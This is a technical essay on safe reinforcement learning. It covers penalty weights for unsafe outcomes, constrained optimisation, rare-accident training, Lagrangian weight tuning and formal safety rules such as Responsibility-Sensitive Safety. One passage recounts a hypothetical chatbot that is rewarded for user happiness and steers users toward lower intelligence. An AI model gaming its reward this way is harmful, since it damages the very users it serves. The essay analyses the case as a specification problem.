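The agreement breaks down when z is above zero. With z = 0.25, the route through s_2 takes an average of 2.33 steps, so the agent prefers that route to s_1 once the penalty for entering s_1 exceeds 2.33. The formula gives 4, because K is now 1 − 2z = 0.5. A penalty of 4 works, but so does a penalty of 3, which gives action a_1 a score of −2.5 and a_2 a score of −2.83. The claim that every smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe is therefore false in the example that introduces it.

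A more serious problem is that the definition of controllability can make the formula divide by zero. Suppose one policy always chooses a_1, and another chooses a_1 in s_0 and a_2 in s_2. The policies differ, but from each state they have the same probability of a safe ending, because the choice in s_2 doesn't affect it. Their recorded difference is therefore 0, which makes K 0. Nangue Tasse and colleagues get 1 − 2z by counting only two "relevant" policies, a restriction their definition doesn't contain.

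The same thing happens in any environment with two equally safe policies. If a robot can walk round a pool of lava on either side without risk, K is 0. Their theorem assumes that K is above 0, so it does not apply to this robot, even though a moderate penalty would keep it out of the lava. They state that deterministic tasks have a controllability of 1, but this task is deterministic and has a controllability of 0.

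Comparing a safest policy only with less safe policies repairs the idea. From a given starting state, the smallest difference in safety between them is the g of the previous section. If the reward range includes 0, D(r_max − r_min) is an upper bound on the range of total task reward. The repaired formula is then essentially B/g. This weight is sufficient but not necessarily the smallest that works.

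Later versions fix part of this by dropping the false claim of an exact formula. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a poster with the same title, uses diameter and controllability only to set lower and upper bounds on the smallest sufficient penalty. It also states that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists don't expect an efficient general method to exist. The poster still assumes a "controllable environment", however, and offers no new definition that would admit two equally safe policies.

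Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, propose a rule that needs no estimate of controllability. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as its penalty. They report that agents using this rule learned safe policies in simulated control tasks.

The four-state chain shows that this rule can also settle on a penalty that is too low. Suppose z = 0 and the agent's estimates are exact for its current best policy. If the penalty for entering s_1 is 1, the best policy goes straight to s_1, so s_0 has a value of −1. State s_2 also has a value of −1, and the end states have a value of 0. The largest difference between these values is 1, so the penalty stays at 1, although it needs to be above 2. In practice, errors in a learner's early estimates may raise the penalty enough, but that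 depends on the training process.

### When people accept some risk

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task that unfolds over time. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a limit on the expected total cost. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible within that limit. If entering a failure state costs 1, every other step costs 0, and failure ends the run, the expected total cost is the violation probability q.

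If the limit on risk is zero, the problem is the one that Massiani and colleagues solve with a finite penalty. One can then delete every action that leaves the viability kernel and look for the best policy among the remaining actions, without a constraint. If the limit is above zero, the best permitted policy may have to choose at random, taking a gamble on some occasions and refusing it on others, like the car in the previous section that drives on 91% of occasions. An ordinary finite Markov decision process, by contrast, always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices.

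Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show why optimizing with a fixed penalty cannot find such a policy. An agent chooses once, at the start, whether to stay where it is, which is safe and earns nothing, or leave, which earns one point and leads to failure. It leaves with probability θ. The discount factor γ is 0.1, so a failure at step t counts as γ^t instead of 1, and people tolerate a discounted risk of 0.01.

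Both the reward and the failure are counted one step into the future, so the expected reward and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The risk stays at or below 0.01 only if θ is at most 0.1. Because the expected reward increases with θ, the best permitted policy leaves with probability 0.1.

Now replace the limit by a penalty of weight c. In the example the penalty arrives one step after the reward, so its expected size is 0.01cθ. The penalised score is

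0.1θ − 0.01cθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1c).

| Penalty weight c | Penalised score | Best choice of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.01θ | 1 (always leave) |
| 10 | 0 | any value |
| 11 | −0.01θ | 0 (never leave) |

The agent always leaves if the penalty weight is below 10 and never leaves if it is above 10. At exactly 10, the reward and the penalty cancel, so every θ from 0 to 1 scores zero. The intended policy, θ = 0.1, is then optimal, but so is the policy that always fails. No weight makes θ = 0.1 the only optimum. If the penalty came at the same time as the reward, the critical weight would be 1 instead of 10, with the same tie.

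The critical weight is the Lagrange multiplier of the risk limit. Strong duality, a result from optimisation theory, guarantees that this weight exists in such problems and that at least one policy is optimal for both the penalised and the constrained problem. When several policies are equally good in the penalised problem, strong duality does not determine which one a learning algorithm will return. Massiani and colleagues note that learning methods based on strong duality typically rely on the assumption that the solution they find respects the limit.

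The example doesn't contradict the remark by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. A weight far enough above 10 keeps the agent within the limit by making it stay put, but the agent then loses the reward that people were willing to take a risk for. The previous section's penalty on risk above the limit would avoid this loss, but a reward assigned to single runs can't include it.

A separate problem is that discounting the risk lets a policy fail more often than the limit suggests. The best permitted policy in the example fails in one run out of ten, although the tolerated risk is 0.01. Later failures count for even less, so at γ = 0.9 a policy that is certain to fail at step 44 has a discounted risk of about 0.0097 and would satisfy the same limit. To limit the probability of a violation, a designer has to leave the risk undiscounted, even if the task reward is discounted.

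### Verdicts that depend on the past

If a verifier only checks for a list of failure states, the current state is enough to tell whether a violation has just happened. A verifier that judges whole trajectories can also check rules that depend on earlier states. Suppose a cleaning robot may enter a building by door A or door B and must leave by the same door, to avoid carrying mud through the rooms. The state records only the robot's current location, not which door it came in by.

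A reward that depends only on the current step can give f(A) or f(B) for entering by door A or B, and h(A) or h(B) for leaving by A or B. The scores of the two acceptable trajectories, which enter and leave by the same door, add up to f(A) + h(A) + f(B) + h(B). The scores of the two unacceptable ones, which enter by one door and leave by the other, have the same sum, so the acceptable trajectories can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, since it only multiplies h by a constant. The penalised reward R + c(R_a − 1) separates the acceptable trajectories from the unacceptable ones because it depends on both doors.

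Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, turn this kind of observation into a theorem. A Markov reward function depends on the current state, and perhaps on the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. They consider three ways of describing a task:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a partial ordering of policies from better to worse
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length

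If a task is described as a set of acceptable policies, a reward function must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. If the task is an ordering of policies, their expected rewards must follow that order. If it is an ordering of trajectories, their discounted total rewards must follow it. The theorem states that for each of these three descriptions, there is some environment and some task that no Markov reward function can express. The proof covers finite environments and policies that make no random choices.

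A reward function can sometimes satisfy the loose version but not the strict one. In one of their examples, an agent has two actions in each of two states, and the only unacceptable policy is to choose the second action in both. The strict version requires the other three policies to all be optimal, but then both actions are equally good in each state, so the unacceptable policy is optimal too. Under the loose version, giving the second action a lower reward in each state is enough, because it ranks the unacceptable policy last.

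These standards are demanding, and a designer who wants a robot that leaves by the right door doesn't need every acceptable policy to score well. Rewarding the robot for using door A both times makes an acceptable policy optimal, and this reward doesn't depend on the past. But the designer has then chosen the solution in advance, and the robot can no longer use door B when that would do the task better. The impossibility matters most when people want the task reward to determine which of the policies accepted by the verifier is best, as it does in the penalty construction.

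Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that take an environment and a task of any of the three kinds and either construct a suitable Markov reward function or determine that none exists. The algorithms run in polynomial time, but they need a full description of the environment, which a learning agent usually lacks.

The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. If the state includes the door by which the robot entered, a per-step reward can subtract c when the robot leaves by the other one. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes a general form of this approach, the reward machine. It has a finite set of memory states and a rule that updates the memory after every step. The reward for a step may depend on the current memory as well as on what just happened. For the two doors, three memory states are enough: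 not yet inside, entered by A, and entered by B.

For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discount, this reproduces the penalty construction exactly if the memory records whatever the verdict depends on and the last step gives c(R_a − 1). Adding memory increases the number of states. For a robot with 1,000 possible positions in a building, the three memory values raise the number of states to as many as 3,000. If the verdict can depend on every detail of the past, the memory has to hold the whole history, and with 10 possible observations per step there are 10^20 possible histories of 20 steps.

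### Goals for runs without an end

Memory is not always enough for goals about runs that never end. Engineers often write such goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language that adds words for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", to statements about the current state. A designer might require that the floor is always dry, that the cauldron is eventually full, or that the robot always eventually returns to its charger. Alur and colleagues score a policy by the probability that its infinite run satisfies the formula. For "the floor is always dry", this probability is 1 − q.

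In their first negative result, Alur and colleagues prove that no correct translation into discounted reward machines exists for all formulas of linear temporal logic if the environment stays as it is. A correct translation must guarantee that every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. The translator knows the formula, the states, the actions, the starting state, and the labels marking which statements hold in each state. It doesn't know the transition probabilities, because a learning agent has to discover those.

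Suppose that a robot must eventually reach a goal and earns one point on arrival. A fast route gets it there in one step with probability 0.8 and otherwise traps it forever. A slow route has one chance in a thousand of success at each step, but the robot can keep trying, so it is certain to arrive eventually. The slow route therefore satisfies the formula with higher probability. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, however, the fast route has an expected discounted reward of 0.79 and the slow one only 0.09. A discount factor much closer to 1 would favor the slow route, but if that route were slower still, the fast one would again have the higher reward. Alur and colleagues mention published methods that work for some value of the discount factor but don't give a way to compute it.

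Their robustness result bears on ε-maximisers. A reduction is robust if policies that are close to optimal for the reward are also close to optimal for the original goal. They let the reduction change the environment too, provided an agent can simulate the new environment by taking steps in the old one. Even so, no robust reduction to discounted rewards exists for safety goals ("never enter these states") or reachability goals ("eventually enter one of these states").

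The cauldron robot can show why safety goals cause trouble. Suppose that at every step it can wait in one of two places. The first is perfectly safe, but in the second it has a one in ten million chance per step of knocking over a tap and flooding the room. If it waits in the second place forever, a flood is eventually certain, so q = 1. With c = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is only about 0.0099. If there is no other reward, the exact optimum is still to wait in the safe place, but the policy that is certain to flood the room is an ε-maximiser for ε = 0.01. Raising c to a million helps in this room, but not in one where the chance per step is a thousand times smaller.

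The weight (B + ε)/(δ − q*) from Section 2 is still sufficient because the penalty subtracts the full c for a violation, no matter when it happens. If a designer discounts the penalty instead, the optimal policy in this example is still safe, but the guarantee no longer covers policies that fall slightly short of the optimum. This matters in practice because training rarely finds an exact optimum.

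Alur and colleagues prove a related result about learning. For discounted rewards, some algorithms will, with high probability, choose only a limited number of bad policies before settling on good ones. The limit depends on the numbers of states and actions and on the required accuracy and confidence, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. No algorithm has such a guarantee for safety or reachability goals. In the example of the two waiting places, a learner would need on the order of ten million steps in the second place to see a single flood. A smaller risk would take longer to notice, even with the same number of states and actions.

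Some methods can restore a guarantee by assuming that certain properties of the transition probabilities are known, and others by considering only runs of a known length. For example, if the waiting problem lasts 1,000 steps, the second waiting place causes a flood with a probability of at most 0.0001, which is within δ = 0.001 even if the robot never notices the danger.

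## Why training with a very large penalty can miss the safe policy

The guarantees of the last two sections cover policies whose penalised reward is optimal or within ε of optimal. A training algorithm still has to find such a policy, without access to the exact expected reward E_π[R] or violation probability q. It runs its current policy many times, scores the runs, and adjusts the policy slightly in the direction that seems to raise the scores. This can fail if violations are too rare to show up in the runs, or so common at the start that the penalty dominates the scores.

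### Accidents too rare to learn from

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued against relying on a large penalty, four years before their Remark 1. They consider a car learning to overtake. A run without an accident scores between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes, and a run with an accident scores −c. If accidents have probability q, they lower the expected score by about cq. When cq is far below 1, a reckless policy can outscore a careful one by completing more overtakes. So c must be far above 1/q to hold accidents to probability q.

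The paper then works out what such a weight does to the variance of the score:

Var[R] ≥ qc² − (qc + 1 − q)².

The first term is a lower bound on the average squared score, because accidents happen with probability q and each contributes c². The second term is the largest possible square of the average score. If q is small and c is at least 1/q, the right side is close to qc², which is at least 1/q.

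Suppose the target is one accident in a billion runs, so q = 10^−9. Then c must be at least 10^9, and the variance is also at least about 10^9. The average of n runs has a standard error of √(variance/n), so estimating the mean score to within 0.1 takes 10^9/0.01 = 10^11 runs. This is a modest level of accuracy, since accident-free runs differ by at most 2 points. In the paper's main driving example, a run lasts about 25 seconds, so 10^11 runs would take about 79,000 years of driving. With c ten times larger, the estimate takes 10^13 runs.

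A smaller weight would reduce the noise, but accidents would be just as hard to find. The car has one every 1/q runs on average, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that any algorithm maximising the expected reward needs at least about 1/q runs. Rescaling the scores, which is common in language-model training, shrinks the task reward along with the noise. Another standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as an estimate of the average score, from each run's score. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this too, because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

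The argument matters most late in training. Early on, the policy crashes often, and measuring an accident rate of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes only about 10,000 runs. At a rate of 10^−9, the same relative precision takes about 10^11 runs. Training can therefore reduce accidents quickly at first and then reach a point where we can't tell whether it is still reducing them.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, extend the argument from the score to its gradient, the direction in which training changes a neural network's parameters. They assume that ordinary driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, so leaving it out doesn't change the average gradient. Under this assumption, they prove that if one sample in a million is safety-critical, leaving out the rest reduces the gradient's variance by a factor of at least a million. The critical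 samples must include near misses as well as crashes, because the network also has to learn how to avoid a crash.

Their proof of the million-fold gain also assumes that squared gradients are about as large in ordinary samples as in critical ones. A very large penalty breaks this assumption because it multiplies the gradient of an accident by roughly c. Accidents then supply nearly all the variance, so leaving out ordinary driving removes very little of it. To reduce the variance much, a designer would have to make dangerous situations more frequent, for instance by staging them in a simulator, and then correct for the change in frequency. Liu and Feng point out that the variance of such corrections can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most existing tests of this kind cover only short scenes with few road users.

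### Constraints outside the learned part

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues responded to the problem by splitting the policy in two. One part learns what they call Desires, by maximising an expected reward. The Desires are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to, go ahead of, or keep clear of each nearby vehicle. The other part, which doesn't learn, plans a path of ten positions, a tenth of a second apart, and gives each possible path a cost for departing from the Desires. If the car is supposed to give way, for example, a path has a higher cost when it reaches the crossing point less than half a second after the other vehicle.

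The planner chooses the best-scoring path that satisfies a set of hard constraints. Every position on the path must be on the road and away from where other vehicles are expected at about that time. This needs no penalty weight, because the planner excludes forbidden paths regardless of their reward. The learned part no longer has to learn to avoid accidents from rare examples of them.

The authors tried the design in a simulated "double merge", where cars arrive from both sides and many need to cross to the other side. They used proprietary software and data, call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, and give no accident rates. The design's safety depends on the constraints and on the predictions of where other vehicles will go. Each path covers only one second, but a car travelling at 16 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs two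 seconds to stop. A path could therefore satisfy both constraints and still end outside the viability kernel, in a state from which a crash is unavoidable, unless further constraints prevent this.

Engineers also have to write the constraints as a program, which is the difficulty in the second claim of Remark 1. "Stay on the road" is easy enough to write, but the designers of the cars that locked out their passengers would have needed to foresee that outcome to forbid it.

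### When a beginner learns not to try

A large penalty can also stop an agent from practising. Suppose the cauldron robot at first floods the room in 10% of its attempts. With c = 1,010, the sufficient weight from Section 2, it loses 101 points per attempt on average, while standing still scores 0. The robot soon learns to stand still and so gets no more practice, even though a skilled robot could fill the cauldron without any flood and score almost 1.

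An attempt that earns at most 1 point scores better than standing still only if its flood risk is below 1/1,010, or about 0.001. The penalty weight that makes the final policy safe therefore also makes practice score worse than standing still until the robot is almost safe. Standing still is a local optimum, though not the best policy. Every small change lowers the score, so training stays there.

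An agent earns little task reward early in training, so a large penalty may lead it to satisfy the constraint, ignore the task and quickly settle in a poor local optimum. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) consider this a plausible reason for poor results with fixed penalties.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the effect of penalty size in a small grid world where an agent had to walk round a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. The agent earned 1 point at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and in a quarter of its steps a random action replaced the one it chose. They trained it for 10,000 episodes with penalties between 0 and 5 and averaged the results over 70 runs. Small penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, while large ones made training take longer. A penalty that the agent estimated for itself gave a good balance between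 safety and training time.

The large penalties slowed this agent down but did not stop it. One likely reason is that it chose a random action 10% of the time throughout training, so it kept trying routes it had already learned to avoid. In a small grid, that is enough to find the goal eventually. A robot with many joints is much less likely to discover a skilled movement through random actions.

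### Adjusting the weight during training

The main alternative to a fixed penalty is to change c as training proceeds. Researchers had long used Lagrange multipliers in this way when Tessler and colleagues combined the idea with an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts future reward. In the notation used here, their algorithm repeats these steps:

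1. Run the current policy and record rewards and violations.
2. Subtract c times the violations from the rewards, and train the critic to predict the penalised total.
3. Change the actor slightly so that the critic's prediction rises.
4. Compare the measured violation rate q̂ with the permitted rate δ, and replace c by max{0, c + η(q̂ − δ)}, where η is a small step size.

The critic learns fastest and the penalty weight c changes slowest, so the policy has time to adapt to each value of c. If c starts low, the agent can practise before violations incur a large penalty. Training this way also provides the estimate across many runs that a bounded-risk constraint needs.

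Tessler and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a policy within the limit, although not necessarily the best one. The proof assumes that every local minimum of the measured cost already satisfies the limit, and that the critic's discounted version of the cost has a similar property. The proof doesn't apply if a network can get stuck where the violation rate is still too high but every small change increases it.

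They first tested the algorithm on a simulated Mars rover, whose shortest route passed the most rocks, with limits of 1% and 50% on the probability of a crash. It learned faster and more steadily than a standard multiplier method without a critic. They then trained six simulated robots to move with an average motor torque of no more than 25% and compared the adjusted weight with several fixed ones. Each entry gives average torque and reward:

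| Robot | No penalty | c = 0.1 | c = 100 | Adjusted c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
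| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

No fixed weight suited all six robots. With c = 0.1, the ant kept most of its reward, the half-cheetah lost all of it, and the swimmer still exceeded the limit. The adjusted weight avoided the worst outcomes, but it left three robots slightly over the limit. On the walker, training without any penalty satisfied the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as training with the adjusted weight.

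The humanoid used more torque at c = 100 than at c = 0.1. This can't happen when training finds the exact optimum and the penalty applies to the measured quantity, because raising c then never increases that quantity at the optimum. Training may have failed, or the robot may have learned to fall over early. The penalty adds up over a run, so a short run can have a small total penalty even if the average torque per step, which the table reports, is high.

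An adjusted weight also reacts late. If δ = 0.001 and half the runs in an early batch are violations, c rises by 0.499η. A batch without violations lowers it by only 0.001η, so it takes 499 clean batches to undo the increase. During that time the agent is more cautious than it needs to be. When c is too low, the agent violates the limit until c has risen enough.

In Section 3's example, an agent either stays or leaves, and the critical weight is 10. During training, the weight c can swing above and below 10 while the agent alternates between leaving too rarely and too often. The agent's average risk over all of training may be close to the limit even if the final policy's risk is not.

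*CSPO*, published in 2026, adds an immediate correction. While the policy is over the limit, the weight is effectively

c + α · (excess cost)/‖∇‖²,

where α is between 0 and 1 and ‖∇‖ measures how steeply the cost changes with the network's parameters. If the excess is 5, α is 0.3 and the steepness is 1, the correction adds 1.5 to the weight. If the steepness is 10, it adds only 0.015, because a small change in the parameters is then enough. The correction vanishes once the policy is back within the limit. In tests on a simulated humanoid, recovery took an average of 2.3 training epochs where the cost was flat and 6.2 where it was steep, and almost no reward was lost during recovery.

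Milosevic and colleagues (2025) instead use a penalty that begins before the policy reaches the limit. Each update can raise the predicted cost by up to 5% of the gap between the current cost and the limit without a penalty. If the limit is 25 and the current cost is 15, an increase of up to 0.5 is not penalized. The policy therefore approaches the limit gradually. They chose this design because a neural network that reaches the limit too early may get stuck in a local optimum with low reward.

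They also found that staying within the limit from early in training seemed to improve the final reward. This need not contradict the argument about practice, because their tasks permit an average cost of 25, so a beginner can make some mistakes without a penalty. The penalty in Remark 1 applies to every mistake.

The 2016 argument about rare events applies to all of these methods. An algorithm that adjusts c to meet a limit of 10^−9 still has to tell whether q̂ is above or below that limit. *CSPO* also needs an accurate gradient of the cost, and the paper warns that this gradient can be noisy when costs are sparse. Costs are very sparse when they come from a verifier that gives one verdict at the end of a run and rarely objects.

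### Conflicting results on Safety Gym

OpenAI's Safety Gym is a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. Nangue Tasse and colleagues used it to compare a penalty with two constrained methods, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. They set the penalty from the agent's own value estimates, so it varied during training but didn't depend on a cost limit. They modified a navigation task so that hitting a hazard ended the run, and set the constrained methods' cost limit to zero. The constrained agents earned high rewards but still collided relatively often. The penalised agent collided far less often and earned somewhat lower rewards.

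When runs continued after a collision, as in the original task, and the limit was 25, the penalised agent still violated less during training but struggled to earn reward while avoiding the hazards. The paper's theory covers only unsafe states that end a run. An agent penalised at every step inside a hazard may lose many times the intended amount.

The zero limit in the modified task also put TRPO-Lagrangian at a disadvantage. Measured cost is never negative, so the update rule above can raise the weight but never lower it. A zero limit also violates Slater's condition. The penalty worked better in this setting, but the results don't show how the constrained methods would do with a small positive limit.

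*CSPO* reports different results on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later version of the benchmark, with a limit of 25 and five runs per method. The paper compares its method with eleven others. Two of them are PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its weight in the basic way, and CPPO-PID, which damps the adjustments to reduce swings. Each entry gives reward and cost:

| Method | Navigation (PointGoal) | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
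|---|---|---|---|
| *CSPO* | 23.8, 23.7 | 1,692, 7.1 | 2,008, 15.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8, 22.0 | 607, 22.6 | 1,841, 24.6 |
| CPPO-PID | 6.4, 25.1 | 1,579, 21.4 | 2,798, 24.2 |

*CSPO* earned the most reward within the cost limit on all four navigation tasks, but several methods beat it on the half-cheetah. P3O, which penalises only the cost above the limit, earned a reward of 1,255 on the hopper at a cost of 24.4. PPO-Lagrangian earned about half that reward, although its results varied widely between runs. So even within one benchmark, adjusting the weight doesn't always beat a well-chosen penalty.

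The studies disagree partly because they test different things. A cost limit of 25 permits repeated violations, while ending a run at the first collision is closer to the verifier's yes-or-no verdict. The evidence for penalties is strongest when runs end at the first collision, but it comes from simulations in which collisions happen often enough for the agent to learn from them.

### Situations that training never produced

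Suppose training produces a policy with the highest possible penalised reward and no violations. Reward and violations are both averaged over the trajectories the training environment can produce, so two policies that behave identically in all of those trajectories have the same score at every value of c, even if one of them causes a violation in every other situation.

Suppose every cauldron in training has a red line just below the brim. One policy stops pouring when the cauldron is full, and another stops when the water reaches the line. Both score perfectly in training. On a cauldron without a line, the second policy keeps pouring and floods the room. If such cauldrons make up 1% of those the robot later meets, its violation probability is 0.01, which is ten times the limit of δ = 0.001. Raising c from a thousand to a billion during training would not have changed this, because neither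 policy incurred the penalty there.

Testing under the training conditions can't reveal the difference either. If a policy completes n independent runs without a violation, one can be 95% confident that q is below about 3/n. So 3,000 clean runs support an upper limit of about 0.001, but only for situations drawn the same way as those in the test.

The double-merge training shows how such a gap can arise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divided the simulated cars into two groups, trained one group while the other served as reference drivers, then switched the roles, for ten rounds. The cars first imitated human drivers, then practised against each other. If they came to rely on other cars making room in a way that human drivers don't, nothing in the simulator would have penalised it. Liu and Feng expect errors in modelling other road users' rare behaviour to create this kind of gap between simulation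 and reality.

Hard constraints have an advantage here because the planner checks them on every path while the car is driving, including on roads that never appeared in training, whereas a penalty has no further effect once training ends. But the planner has to predict where other vehicles will go, and its predictions may fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the learned policy.

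## Writing an intended goal as a function a computer can evaluate

The results so far apply only if somebody has supplied R_a. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called supplying it the real difficulty but didn't say what makes R_a hard to write. People may not agree on a definition, the definition may use facts that the program can't read, or it may take too long to evaluate.

Traffic law requires drivers to take "reasonable care" not to harm others, but the term has no agreed definition. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that what counts as careful follows social norms that change over time, and that courts clarify it case by case after accidents. Somebody has to choose a definition before a programmer can write this goal as a function, and more sensors or faster computers wouldn't change that.

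In an example from the 2020 paper, a company rewards a chat-bot for making its users happy. The chat-bot finds that people with lower IQs tend to be happier, and steers its users towards a life of carelessness and fun. The rule "Users' IQ must not fall" is clear, but no function of a record of conversations and moods can apply it, because the record doesn't contain anyone's IQ. A person reading the record might not notice the decline either. The company would have to collect new data, for instance by testing its users' IQ every year.

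Chess shows that a goal can have an exact definition and still take too much computation to evaluate. "White can force a win from this position" is exactly defined, and the board contains every relevant fact. A program could check whether it is true by searching all continuations, but chess has roughly 10^44 legal positions, so no computer could finish the search from the opening position. Programs can give the answer for positions with seven or fewer pieces because researchers have worked out all of those in advance.

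All three difficulties can arise for a single goal. A verifier that flags when self-driving cars lead to social unrest would need a definition of unrest, data that no car records, and a simulation of the economy.

### How the cost of checking grows

A program needs little computation to check a finished record against a rule in temporal logic, the language of "always" and "eventually" from Section 3. Suppose the rule is "whenever the floor is wet, it is eventually dry again", and the record has five steps: dry, wet, wet, dry, wet. The program works backwards and marks "eventually dry" true at a step if the floor is dry at that step or if "eventually dry" is true at the next one. That makes it false at step 5 and true at steps 1 to 4. The floor is wet at step 5, so the rule fails there and R_a = 0.

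The program visits each step once for each part of the formula. Checking a million-step record against a ten-part formula takes about ten million simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. The designer still has to decide how to treat a record that ends while the floor is wet, because the floor may have dried just afterward.

The computation needed rises sharply if the rule is "the robot must not flood the room if it could have avoided it". The record contains what the robot did but not what it could have done, so the program has to search for a plan that avoids the flood. With ten actions to choose from at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible plans.

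In a small world, a program can avoid trying every sequence of actions by working backwards from the last step and storing the best result for each state. This takes time proportional to the number of states. But each extra yes-or-no fact about the world, such as whether a door is open, doubles that number, and 100 such facts give about 10^30 states. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any sequence of actions, however long, reaches a given goal in such a world. An efficient general method would therefore give an efficient way to solve every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time, and few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. Calculating q*, the lowest achievable violation probability in Section 2, is difficult for the same reason.

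If the world is deterministic and somebody proposes a plan for keeping the floor dry, the program can check whether it would have worked by simulating 20 steps. But to conclude that no plan would have worked, the program has to rule out every possible one.

Some questions cannot be answered by any general method. Suppose an agent writes software, and whether the software is acceptable depends on what it will do later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

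The proof turns a checker for any such property into a checker for stopping. For example, imagine that a checker could decide whether any given program has the property "never opens the tap". For any program P, we could then write a new program that runs P without access to the tap and opens the tap if P stops. The new program opens the tap exactly when P stops, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can decide this in general.

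Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program, so a designer can still build a system that a particular checker can handle. A program without loops or recursion, for example, is certain to stop. A designer can also require a proof with each program and set R_a = 0 whenever the proof is missing or wrong, since checking a proof step by step is mechanical. However, the verifier will reject some harmless programs.

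Real computers have finite memory, so their behaviour is decidable in principle, but a single kilobyte has 2^8192 possible contents, too many to check one by one. Cryptographers have also found that, under standard assumptions, there are AI models for which no filter using much less computing power than the model itself can catch everything harmful.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Three years before Remark 1, the same authors wrote an intuitive goal as a formula because of the problem of rare accidents from Section 4. To show by test driving that a car causes at most one death per billion hours, engineers would need to drive it for about a billion hours, or some thirty billion miles, and they would have to start again after every change to the software.

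They first considered the goal of having no accidents and rejected it. On a road with several lanes, a neighbouring car can swerve into yours whatever you do, so only a car that stays parked could guarantee it. They replaced it with the goal of not being to blame for an accident, which they treat as one interpretation of reasonable care. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises five rules:

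- don't hit the car in front
- don't cut in recklessly
- don't insist on your right of way
- be careful where you can't see well
- avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another

Even the rule about the car in front needs work. "Whoever hits another car from behind is to blame" gives the wrong answer when the front car rolls backwards down a hill. For cars that both drive forwards, RSS requires the rear car to keep a gap of at least

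d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

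Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with assumed values of ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 = 65.4 metres and the front car 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
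| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 or harder | 22.0 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. It may accelerate at a rate of up to a until the response time is over, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is standing still, it must not start. They prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front. Before any collision, there must be a first moment when the gap becomes too small, and at that moment it is still just large enough for the proper response to prevent the collision. Once the gap is safe again, or the car has stopped and later starts from a safe distance, the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment.

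This is why checking RSS takes little computation. A trajectory is acceptable if the car responded properly at every step, which the program can determine from the speeds, the gap and the time since the gap became unsafe. It doesn't have to predict the distant future or compute the viability kernel from Section 3.

The program can also consider other cars one at a time. Each of them sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and staying within the lowest limit satisfies them all. With 20 cars nearby, the program does 20 short calculations. If it instead had to check every combination of what those cars might do, with three options for each car, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations.

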